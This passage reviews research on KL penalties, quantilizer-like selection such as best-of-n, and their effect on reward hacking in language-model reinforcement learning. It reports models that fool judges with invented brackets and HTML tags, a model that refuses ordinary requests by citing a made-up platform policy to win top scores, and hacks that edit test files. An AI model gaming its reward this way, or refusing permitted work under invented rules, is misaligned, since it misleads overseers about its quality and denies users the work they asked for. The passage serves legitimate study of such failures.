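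In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of training to a base model with a trillion parameters, more than 100 times the size of most models in these comparisons. In the first stage, they kept a KL penalty against the frozen base model to stabilize training. One threat to stability at this scale was a small numerical mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that updates the model. This mismatch grows over long answers and can make training collapse. They then collected the shortest correct solutions from the trained model, trimmed them further, and used them to retrain the original base model. In the second stage of reinforcement learning, they removed the penalty because they expected it to limit exploration unnecessarily.

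The finished model performed well on seven difficult maths benchmarks. Tang and colleagues present dropping the penalty in the second stage as a design choice and don't compare it with a second stage that kept the penalty. The smaller experiments do fit their reasoning that the penalty is most useful while training is unstable, and hinders the model once it has a sound starting point and needs to move beyond it.

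### A fault in the usual penalty

Many of these comparisons test a penalty that is not quite a KL penalty, because they use GRPO's usual way of estimating the divergence, mentioned earlier. The error is large enough to affect how we should read the results.

For each token the model samples, let y be the reference policy's probability for that token divided by the current model's. The usual estimate, called K3, is

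y − ln y − 1.

This estimate gives the correct divergence when averaged over many samples from the current model. But training depends on its slope, which determines how hard each update pushes a sampled token's probability up or down. A true KL penalty pushes the token's log-probability with strength β ln y, while K3, used as a loss term, pushes it with strength β(y − 1). The table compares the two, with a plus sign for an upward push.

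| Reference policy's probability | Current model's probability | y | True KL penalty | K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 100 | +4.6β | +99β |
| 10% | 0.001% | 10,000 | +9.2β | +9,999β |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.01 | −4.6β | −0.99β |

When the model has almost stopped producing a token that the reference policy often produces, K3 corrects far too strongly on the rare occasions when that token is sampled. It corrects too weakly, with a strength of at most β, when the model has started producing tokens that the reference policy almost never produces. On average, K3 acts as a penalty on KL(π₀‖π), which mainly discourages the model from dropping behavior that is common under the reference policy. Mild optimization needs the opposite emphasis, because its purpose is to keep an agent from adopting options that the reference policy would almost never choose.

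In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on a large open model, DeepSeek explains that the oversized pushes make training updates noisy, which lowers the quality of the model's answers and can destabilize training. To fix this, DeepSeek multiplies K3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability when it was sampled. Just after sampling, this ratio is 1, so the value of the estimate doesn't change, but its slope does because the ratio depends on the model. The slope of K3 alone is 1 − y, and the multiplication adds y − ln y − 1. The sum is −ln y, exactly the slope a true KL penalty requires. Zhang and colleagues independently point out that GRPO's penalty lacks this weight.

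He, Liu, Liao and their colleagues all give the K3 formula for their penalties. K3 pulls a model back towards the reference policy too strongly, so the Skywork experiment may overstate the cost of a correctly computed penalty. This may also make the penalty look better in NVIDIA's experiment, because strong pressure to keep doing everything the reference policy does is a good way to keep output varied.

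The bias can't explain all of the evidence against the penalty. In the passage that introduces its corrected estimate, DeepSeek also reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for maths. Zhang and colleagues designed their method so that its updates match the stated objective, and they also got better results with the smaller β. A correct penalty probably still lowers performance somewhat in maths training, but neither source gives numbers that show by how much.

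### Abilities the reward doesn't measure

A maths checker scores only maths answers, so training could erode other abilities, such as writing a clear letter or recalling history, without lowering the reward. If the penalty helps to preserve these abilities, comparing maths scores alone overstates the harm it does to overall performance. Han and colleagues describe the penalty as critical to preserving the base model's capabilities, although their own comparison covers only maths problems.

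Training on reasoning problems without a KL penalty evidently doesn't have to damage general knowledge. Hu and colleagues trained a 32B model this way, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, rose from 83.3% to 84.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version, its score rose from 55.1% to 74.4%, compared with 69.2% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained model.

This is only partly reassuring. Harder multiple-choice questions reward step-by-step reasoning, so better reasoning could hide some loss of knowledge. The tests also don't cover conversation, style or the refusal of dangerous requests. Hu and colleagues don't report the same tests for a penalized 32B model, which might have gained either more or less than the unpenalized one.

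The trainer computes the divergence on the training questions, so a penalty in maths training directly restrains only how the model answers maths problems. The penalty preserves the model's other behaviour only to the extent that it depends on the same parts of the network. In NVIDIA's first run, programming scores fell even though the training tasks included programming and the penalty was on.

A developer can protect other abilities more directly by continuing to train them. DeepSeek trains on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together in a single stage of reinforcement learning, and says this avoids the forgetting that is common when a model is trained in separate stages. For general tasks, a model scores answers against a list of criteria written for each prompt. This approach needs more data and computing time than a KL penalty, and it brings back rewards that a fixed rule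 can't check.

### Effect sizes and noise

Two training runs with identical settings can end with different scores, so a small difference between a penalized and an unpenalized model may be due to chance. The best way to measure this noise is to repeat each run several times. Han and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, so we have to estimate the noise from indirect evidence, as we do for the other comparisons.

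Part of the variation in results comes from the tests. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. When He and colleagues averaged eight answers per problem, sampling alone gave the difference between two models a standard error of up to 4.6 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues used 32 answers per problem, which lowers the maximum to 2.3 points. Han and colleagues tested far more problems but took only one answer to each. If we treat the problems as a random sample, the difference between two of their averages has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, or somewhat less if the two models tend to fail on the same problems.

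Scores also change during training. Zhang and colleagues report each method's best and final scores. On AIME 2024, standard GRPO reached 44.0% at its best and finished at 37.5%. For the method in their comparison of penalties, the best score was 0.9 points above the final score on AIME 2024 and 2.7 points above it on AIME 2025. These gaps suggest that stopping at a different step can matter as much as changing β, but they are an imperfect substitute for repeated runs because the best of many scores is partly luck.

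| Comparison | Model | Effect of weakening or removing the penalty | Standard error from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, β from 0.001 to 0, correct answer only | Qwen3, 1.7B | +0.60 points | About 0.6 points |
| Han and colleagues, same change, brevity bonus | Qwen3, 1.7B | +0.18 points | About 0.6 points |
| Han and colleagues, same change, self-aligned bonus | Qwen3, 1.7B | −0.82 points | About 0.6 points |
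| He and colleagues, β from 0.001 to 0 | Qwen trained on R1 output, 7B | Better on AIME 2024 (graph only) | Up to 4.6 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, β from 0.001 to 0.0001 | Qwen3, 4B | Better on AIME 2024 and 2025 (graph only) | Up to 2.3 points on each |
| Hu and colleagues, β not stated | Qwen2.5, 7B | Better average on three tests (graph only) | Up to 1.2 points, with 16 answers per question |
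| Liu and colleagues, β from 0.0001 to 0 | Qwen trained on R1 output, 1.5B | Less varied output, no test scores | – |
| Liao and colleagues, β from 0.0001 to 0 | Qwen2-VL | Training collapsed, no test scores | – |

All three printed differences are smaller than two standard errors, and those errors don't include the noise between training runs. The graphs from Skywork, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Zhang and colleagues all show a difference in the same direction. Together they are stronger evidence than any one graph that KL penalties reduce performance in maths. But researchers who find that a simpler method works have more reason to publish the comparison than those who find no difference.

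Other training choices can matter far more. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with a longer answer limit, GRPO finished at 37.5% on AIME 2024 and another method, DAPO, at 54.4%. DAPO's designers recommend dropping the KL penalty, but the method also changes which questions the model trains on, how far each update can go and how the reward treats overlong answers. We therefore can't tell from these scores how much of the 17-point gap came from removing the penalty.

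### What developers do now

Published recipes increasingly adjust the penalty to the task and the stage of training. Skywork and Open-Reasoner-Zero use no penalty, while NVIDIA used β = 0.0001 with resets. DeepSeek varies the strength by subject and uses a weak or zero penalty for some, including maths, but doesn't list the values. *Ring-Zero*, the most recent of these projects, starts with a penalty and later removes it. Companies that don't publish their training methods may do something else.

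Training with β set to zero still has other limits. Most of these methods clip their updates, so the objective doesn't reward raising a token's probability more than about 20% above its level when the model sampled the answer. DeepSeek also ignores wrong answers that the model has become much less likely to give since it produced them. These rules limit each step, but the changes can still add up, since fifty increases of 20% multiply a probability by about 9,100. Without the KL penalty, no term in the objective pulls the model back towards the reference policy.

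## KL penalties when the reward is flawed

When a model can raise its score by exploiting mistakes in the reward, a KL penalty sometimes prevents a large loss in true performance. In other experiments the penalty was too weak to help, and in one it preserved errors that training would otherwise have removed. More selective restraints on training usually lead to higher true performance, but they don't limit how far the model moves from its reference policy.

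### The rise and fall of true performance

Most studies of this problem copy a design from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then trained a language model to score well on a proxy and measured its true performance with the gold model.

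The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the change in gold score with the curve

d(a − b ln d), where d = √KL,

and a and b depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at ln d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at ln d = a/b. At that point d is e times its value at the peak, so the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times as large. A model that performs best at 20 nats would therefore lose its whole improvement by about 148 nats.

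Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score that the model reached at a given divergence but didn't measurably raise the gold score. In effect, the penalty only stopped training earlier. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings, but it fits the theory. The best policy under a KL penalty has the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence, which helps only if the extra proxy reward reflects real quality.

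### The same penalty with a sound and a flawed reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of whether the penalty's benefits justify the lost performance, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school maths problems with two kinds of reward. The first used a rule to check the answer. The second used a small language model as a judge, which could see the right answer and scored each response for correctness from 1 to 5. Both rewards also included points for formatting. The table gives the share of test problems each model solved.

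| Correctness reward | Model | Before training | No penalty | β = 0.05 | Effect of the penalty, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | −7.9 |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | −0.5 |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | +3.5 |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | +53.6 |

Models trained without a KL penalty learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and new HTML tags. The larger model ended up solving far fewer problems than it had before training. The penalty recovered about three-quarters of the performance this model lost by training on the judge's scores instead of the rule.

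A developer may not know whether a reward will behave like the rule or like the judge. In that case, the penalty raises average accuracy if the chance of a judge-like reward is above about 1% for the larger model, or about 69% for the smaller one. These figures are rough because the larger model's results come from single runs and the smaller model's 3.5-point gain could be due to chance. The researchers also took β from other experiments without tuning it for maths.

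The penalty also helped in their instruction-following experiments, where they did tune β. They trained a reward model on the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, then had GPT-4.1 Nano judge the trained models' answers against reference answers. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. For a 3B model, the win rate rose from 26.3% before this training to 44.2% without a penalty and 52.8% with the best KL penalty. For the 0.5B and 1.5B models, training without a penalty barely improved the win rate, while the penalty added 4 to 6 points.

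### Penalties that failed to stop hacking

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found no such benefit. They trained an 8B-parameter Llama 3.1 model to score well with a 14B judge, which rated answers from 0 to 9. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b had provided the judge's training labels and also gave the gold scores. The two judges agreed closely on ordinary answers, with an agreement score of 88 out of 100. During training, the Llama model's scores from the smaller judge rose while its gold scores eventually fell. The researchers tried β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the model hacked the reward in much the same way each time. They tested only one judge and one model and show the results only as curves.

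These penalties were weaker than they look. Each subtracts β units of reward per nat of KL divergence, so its effect depends on the reward's scale. On a scale of 0 to 9, β = 0.1 means that an answer scoring 9 can become e⁴⁰ (about 10¹⁷) times more likely relative to an answer scoring 5. Liu and colleagues also used GRPO, which rescales rewards and so weakens the penalty further when the spread within a group of answers is below one point. They didn't test a much larger β, which might have prevented the hacking but would probably have slowed learning.

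Another of their experiments raises a problem for all studies that use a gold score. When they trained models without a KL penalty against judges that reason before scoring, the gold scores rose almost to the maximum. The researchers read 100 of the Llama model's answers and found that it had learned to refuse requests, cite an invented policy against them and then praise its own refusal. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it claimed that platform policy forbade writing essays, and gpt-oss-120b gave the refusal the top score. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, and the model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark. If someone had compared this model's gold score with that of a penalized model that wrote the essays, the penalty would have appeared to reduce performance.

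Ono, Ackermann and colleagues report another failure of the usual penalty in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, using a proxy reward model trained on 116,000 comparisons. They tried six values of β from 0 to 0.2 and kept 0.01, which gave the best final result. The model's win rate against human-written summaries rose from 15.7% to 55.8%, then fell to 21.0% by the end of training. The gold reward peaked at a divergence of around 100 nats. Stopping at the right moment would have preserved most of the improvement, but a developer without a gold score can't easily tell when that is.

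However, their search tested no β between 0.01 and 0.1. Ackermann and colleagues used the same Pythia model, summarization task and gold reward model, tried six values from 0.03 to 0.08, and reached a win rate of 62.2%. They also trained their proxy on more than twice as many comparisons. When Ono and colleagues trained their own proxy on five times as much data and tuned β again, ordinary penalized training reached 63.3%. The fall to 21.0% was therefore probably due largely to a weak reward model and a coarse search over β.

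### Why a penalty keeps the reference policy's errors

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(R/β) and then rescales, so two equally rewarded answers keep the same probability ratio they had under the reference policy.

Suppose a model solves a programming problem correctly 30% of the time, cheats the tests 10% of the time, and fails them 60% of the time. Correct and cheating programs both get a reward of 1. With β = 0.3, the multiplier is e^(1/0.3), about 28, and the best policy is correct 71% of the time, cheats 24% of the time and fails 5% of the time. As β approaches zero, these figures approach 75%, 25% and zero. The ratio of correct to cheating programs is three to one for every value of β.

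β does matter when cheating earns a higher reward than honest work. With rewards of 1 for cheating and 0.8 for a correct program, the ratio of cheating to correct programs rises by a factor of 7.4 at β = 0.1, but by a factor of only 1.9 at β = 0.3. A KL penalty can therefore limit a hack that scores higher than good work, like the brackets and tags that fooled the maths judge, but it can't reduce the share of a hack that scores the same.

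Training without a KL penalty can reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a model of about 100,000 parameters that answered 64 multiplication problems. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44.1% of the time, and an average of 12.8% of its accepted answers were wrong.

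In one version, the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem. Training without a penalty raised accuracy to 97.8% and cut the share of accepted answers that were wrong to a few per cent. This happened because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. If the checker accepts "17" for one problem and rejects it for the other 63, each rejection makes the model less likely to answer "17" on any problem. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems for which the checker accepted a given wrong answer no longer made a difference.

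Raising β to 0.3 kept the wrong share at its starting level, as the theory predicts, but accuracy was only 82.1%. The penalty lowered true performance by 15.7 percentage points. If the model had given only accepted answers but kept the original mix of right and wrong ones, its accuracy would have been 87.2% (100% minus 12.8%). Preserving the mix therefore accounts for 10.6 points of the loss. The other 5.1 points were lost because the penalized model still sometimes gave answers that the checker rejected.

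The result reverses when the checker makes the same mistake on every problem. If it accepts "17" for all 64 problems, no rejection pushes the model away from that answer. At the learning rate Li and colleagues used for their main results, the final wrong share averaged 16.0% but varied widely between runs. At three times that rate, it rose by 60 percentage points, although the checker's scores were just as good. A penalty that held the wrong share at 12.8% would be very useful there. Even when the wrong answers differed between problems, the two highest learning rates increased the wrong share, and one of them left accuracy at only 27.5%.

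A penalty therefore helps only if the reference policy's mix is better than the one training would reach without the penalty. A developer would struggle to know this in advance, because the model can get equally good scores from the checker in both cases.

Hacks that work on every problem do occur in larger systems. Li and colleagues report that Khalifa and colleagues, in *Countdown-Code* (2026), found that including about 1% hacking demonstrations in a model's earlier training data was enough to prime it to hack during reinforcement learning. The hack was to edit the test file, which works on any problem. If a developer used the primed model as the reference policy, a KL penalty would at best keep the hack's share of passing answers at its starting level. Removing the demonstrations would lower that level.

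### More selective restraint

A KL penalty applies to all movement away from the reference policy, whether it improves the answers or exploits a mistake in the reward. Several newer methods are designed to restrain only movement that is likely to be harmful.

Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, looks for answers on which the reward model is easily wrong. The training algorithm makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average for its group and less likely if it scores below. SignCert-PO calculates how much the final layer of the reward model would have to change to put the answer on the other side of that average. The required change is

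Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where A is the answer's score minus the group average, h is the list of features from which the final layer computes the score, and h̄ is the group's average features. The method multiplies the answer's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a threshold. An answer with a large Δ keeps almost its full influence, while one with Δ below ε pushes training in the opposite direction. In the best setting for the Pythia model, this reversed 40% of the answers in each batch.

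With the same β of 0.01, SignCert-PO had a final win rate of 60.0%, compared with 21.0% for the penalty alone. Two other judges gave different win rates but also strongly preferred SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO took no more time per training step. It still needed a KL penalty, because performance collapsed at β = 0.001 with or without SignCert-PO. When the reward model had trained too long on its preference data, SignCert-PO did worse than the penalty alone, with a best win rate of 56.1% against 64.1%, although these were single runs.

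Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularization, which can replace the KL penalty. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the average reward changes as the model's parameters change. They argue that mistakes in a reward often form narrow peaks, where a slight change in an answer greatly changes its score, whereas real quality varies more smoothly. Their proof assumes continuous actions, unlike a language model's separate tokens, and doesn't rule out broad regions where the reward is wrong. The method increased the time per parameter update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so each training step took only about 1% longer.

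The same researchers also tested the reference resets used in maths training. In theory, a reset has the same effect as a lower β, but resets gave better summaries than any fixed β they tried. Gradually lowering β helped, but resets still did better. Ackermann and colleagues found that late in each round, after the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank and the proxy became more accurate on the model's current answers. They conclude that resets work partly as gradient regularization. Resets need many more training steps.

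The table compares these methods with training that used only a fixed KL penalty. The maths rows give accuracy and the others give win rates.

| Study | Task and model | KL penalty | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues | Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% (resets) |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% (resets) |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% (resets), 59.2% (gradient regularization) |
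| Ackermann and colleagues | Maths with a judge, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 55.5% | 67.8% (gradient regularization) |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Maths with a rule, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72.4% | 75.7% (gradient regularization) |
| Ono and colleagues | Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0% | 60.0% (SignCert-PO) |
| Ono and colleagues | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9% | 66.0% (SignCert-PO) |
| Ono and colleagues | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9% | 48.6% (SignCert-PO) |

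Researchers usually put more effort into their own method than into the baseline, and there are signs of that here. In the maths experiments, Ackermann and colleagues tried two learning rates for gradient regularization but report only one for the KL penalty. Ono and colleagues used gold scores, which a developer wouldn't have, to choose the settings for every method. Even so, the gains are large in several rows, and some appear with more than one model.

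Repairing the reward can help more than any of these restraints. Li and colleagues compared two corrections that each removed the same number of a checker's mistakes. The first stopped the checker from accepting one particular wrong answer on every problem, and the second stopped it from accepting a different wrong answer on each problem. The first left the model 8 percentage points more accurate at one learning rate and 38 points more accurate at a higher one. In Ono and colleagues' summarization task, retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers raised the win rate of ordinary penalized training from 21.0% to 57.6%, nearly matching the win rate of SignCert-PO alone.

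### Mildness or the KL penalty?

Comparing methods at the same divergence from the reference policy can separate the cost of mildness from the cost of using a KL penalty. If the cost came only from staying close to the reference, every method would reach about the same true performance at a given divergence. Ono and colleagues found that SignCert-PO matched or exceeded the gold reward of ordinary training with a fraction of the divergence. Resets also reached higher gold scores than any fixed penalty in the summarization test. Much of the loss in these experiments therefore comes from which changes the KL penalty allows, and a better method could avoid it.

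Laidlaw and colleagues' results in an insulin simulator support this conclusion. Applying the KL penalty to the situations the agent reached, instead of to its actions, removed most of the performance gap between it and an agent trained on the true reward. In their language-model test, switching from KL to the chi-squared divergence made little difference.

Faulty estimates of the divergence may also make the KL penalty look worse than it is. Ackermann and colleagues put the penalty in the training loss, using a standard software library. If the library used the faulty K3 estimate, the penalty only weakly discouraged strings of invented tags, and a correct estimate might have prevented more of the hacking. Li and colleagues calculated the divergence exactly, so their result doesn't have this problem.

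The multiplication experiment is also the only one here with a penalty strong enough to give a useful guarantee. At β = 0.3, no answer can become more than about 28 times as likely as under the reference policy, the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/28. The reference policy's training target gave accepted answers at least 4.9% of the probability on every problem, which is more than 1/28, so the quantilizer would always give an accepted answer. But it would keep the reference policy's mix of right and wrong answers, so its accuracy would be about 87.2%. By this calculation, a quantilizer would lose 10.6 of the 15.7 points, and the other 5.1 come from the KL penalty itself.

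Both designs keep the reference policy's proportions among equally rewarded answers, which causes about two-thirds of the loss in this small example. Gradient regularization and SignCert-PO can avoid that loss because they let training change those proportions. Neither limits how much more likely a rare and harmful answer can become, so a developer who wants that limit can't get it by switching to the better-performing method.

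## Choosing among sampled answers without always taking the top score

A developer can also sample several answers and choose among them, which limits how much more likely any answer becomes without further training. An operator can change how strongly the system selects for high scores at any time. In experiments with faulty scorers, the strongest selection often led to lower true performance than a milder setting. When the scorer is accurate, milder selection only lowers performance.

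### Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

In best-of-n, the model writes n answers to the same prompt, a scoring model gives each one a proxy reward, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. With n = 1 this is the reference policy, and as n grows it approaches a maximizer.

Best-of-n has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, but gains slightly less when scores follow a bell curve. The quantilizer always picks from the top 1/n of the reference policy's answers. Best-of-n favors the very highest scores, but at n = 10 it draws no answers from the top tenth about 35% of the time.

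A true quantilizer is almost as easy to run. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes drawing N answers and picking one at random from the N/M with the highest scores. This approximates a quantilizer with q = 1/M. With 1,000 answers and M = 10, the system picks at random from the top 100. Drawing more answers while keeping M fixed makes the approximation more accurate without making the selection more extreme.

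The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer beats a single ordinary one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n wins at most n/(n + 1) of the time according to the scorer's rankings. If the scorer misranks 1% of pairs of ordinary answers, the true win rate can be up to n percentage points lower. If best-of-n reaches the n/(n + 1) limit, its guaranteed true win rate peaks at 81% with n = 9 and falls below 50% at n = 48. For a quantilizer, the same calculation gives a peak of about 86%, with q = 1/7. These are worst cases, and Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor. They expect it to remain the usual choice.

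### How far best-of-n moves from the reference policy

The standard expression for the KL divergence of best-of-n is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The table compares best-of-n's gain with the most that any policy could gain at the same divergence, for bell-curve scores.

| n | Divergence (nats) | Average gain (standard deviations) | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
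| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Best-of-n gets 92% to 94% of the possible gain, so it is a close substitute for an ideally trained KL-regularized agent.

The expression is exact when scores vary continuously and answers never repeat or tie. Beirami and colleagues prove that in other cases it is only an upper bound. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For long answers with probabilities below one in a billion, the error is therefore at most 0.002 nats at n = 1,000. For short answers it can be large. If a model answers yes or no with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000. Studies that rely on the expression for short answers overstate how far best-of-n has moved from the original model.

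### Two softer procedures

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces the final choice with a weighted draw. The system samples and scores n answers as before, then returns answer i with probability

exp(Rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ/β),

where Rᵢ is its score and β has the same role as in a KL penalty (the paper calls it λ). If three answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and β is 0.1, the system returns them 72%, 27% and 1% of the time. As β approaches zero the procedure becomes best-of-n, and as β grows it becomes the reference policy. The cap of n still applies.

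As the number of samples n grows, soft best-of-n approaches the best policy under a KL penalty with the same β, and the divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A small β requires many samples. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 nats with 14 samples at β = 0.5 and with about 55,000 at β = 0.1.

Best-of-Poisson has one setting, μ, instead of two. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and uses the result as n in best-of-n. With μ = 9, the system samples ten answers on average, usually between 5 and 15, and no answer becomes more than ten times as likely as in a single draw from the model. When the reward is an answer's percentile rank, the KL divergence from the original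 model is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average reward. Ordinary best-of-10 is also only about 0.005 nats from that minimum, so the main advantage of best-of-Poisson is that μ can be adjusted continuously, while n must be a whole number.

### Where true performance peaks

Khalaf and colleagues give an example in which an answer's true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is its score percentile expressed as a fraction. True reward rises up to the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the very top. On a scale where the highest true reward is 1, best-of-n averages 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, 0.32 at n = 80 and 0.03 at n = 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.135 would average 0.80, because it chooses evenly among the top 13.5% of answers, while best-of-n concentrates on the few highest scores.

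Their main theorem is that average true reward changes direction at most once as n or μ increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The pattern depends on whether true reward rises or falls with the score at each end of the score range. If higher scores mean better answers at the bottom of the range but worse answers at the top, average true reward rises and then falls.

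The theorem as stated covers any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose answers are good only if their scores fall between the 60th and 70th percentiles or between the 99.8th and 99.9th. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 10% of the time at n = 1, 13% at n = 2, 2% at n = 15, 25% at n = 700 and under 1% at n = 5,000. The single peak holds if true reward rises and then falls with the score. An operator who doesn't know whether it does can't rule out a higher peak at a larger n after finding one at a small n.

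Khalaf and colleagues call stopping at the peak "hedging", and their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves

∫ r(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

where r(u) is the true reward at percentile u. Raising n slightly shifts probability from answers below the percentile e^(−1/n) to answers above it, and at the peak the shift brings no net gain. In the example above, the solution is n = 12.5. Similar equations give μ for best-of-Poisson and β for soft best-of-n.

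In one test, the researchers generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the proxy's ranking among the top scorers. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen β achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. Both methods used the same n in this comparison, but an operator using best-of-n could also have avoided some of the loss by lowering n.

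They also trained small reward models on a larger one's preferences, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. Soft best-of-n reached the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed near it as n grew. In some runs true reward fell from the start, so it was best not to select at all.

### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a critical size. The paper's alternative uses a chi-squared penalty, so an answer's weight grows in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. In tests on grade-school maths problems, its accuracy didn't fall as n grew. But such a rule can be too cautious. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) ran both methods with up to 1,024 samples and found that best-of-n typically peaked and then declined, while the chi-squared method stopped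 improving early.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, still pick the answer with the highest score but change how answers are scored. They freeze the reward model and train a small second network on ordinary answers from the language model to predict the reward model's internal features. The prediction error tends to be small for familiar kinds of answer and large for unusual ones. For each new answer, the system subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score. This is pessimistic scoring, because it lowers the scores of answers unlike those the second network was trained on. Training the second network requires no human labels, and calculating the error takes about as much compute as scoring an answer.

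The researchers tested this with a 3B Llama model on grade-school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). They trained the second network only on GSM8K answers. The table shows accuracy at each method's best n, then at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | With pessimism | Pessimism alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
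| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, pessimism beat best-of-n by 9.6 points at n = 512, but by only 3.3 points when best-of-n used its own best n. On the other two benchmarks, the most accurate method chose the most familiar-looking answer without using the reward model's score. Using that score evidently lowered accuracy there.

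Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example from the paper, the answer the reward model scored highest was wrong and also broke the required format. For another question, a correct, properly formatted answer rose from 976th of 1,000 to first with pessimism. Accuracy also depended on the weight given to pessimism. On GSM8K at n = 512, it was 71.2% with no pessimism, 76.0% at a weight of 0.4, 81.0% at 0.8 and 79.8% with pessimism alone.

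### A robot with a faulty simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested selection on a simulated robot. At each decision, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements proposed up to 75 short movements. A second simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for progress and safety over the next five control steps. The researchers introduced errors into this second simulator only.

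Each setting was tested for 600 episodes, with ten runs of each of 60 tasks. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot finished without breaking a safety rule, with the share in which it broke one in brackets. "Soft selection" means soft best-of-n at the best of four strengths.

| Error in the scoring simulator | No selection (n = 1) | Hard selection (n = 75) | Soft selection (n = 75) |
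|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object positions | 43.8% (10.3%) | 44.5% (9.8%) | 45.8% (8.2%) |
| Arm responds too weakly | 43.8% (10.3%) | 48.7% (7.8%) | 53.0% (5.2%) |
| Arm responds too strongly | 43.8% (10.3%) | 47.8% (9.5%) | 52.2% (7.2%) |
| None | 43.8% (10.3%) | 49.8% (4.5%) | – |

With either arm error, soft selection produced over 4 points more safe completions than hard selection. Each difference has a standard error of about 2.9 points, and picking the best of four strengths after seeing the results exaggerates the gain. The advantage of 8 to 9 points over no selection is better supported, though the softest setting lost most of it.

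Soft selection with a faulty simulator also produced more safe completions than hard selection with an accurate one. One explanation is that the score covers only the next five steps, so even an accurate simulator gives an imperfect measure of whether the robot will finish safely. Testing soft selection with the accurate simulator would help settle this. Hard selection with the accurate simulator reached about 50% safe completions at n = 5, and sampling 15 times as many movements barely increased that rate.

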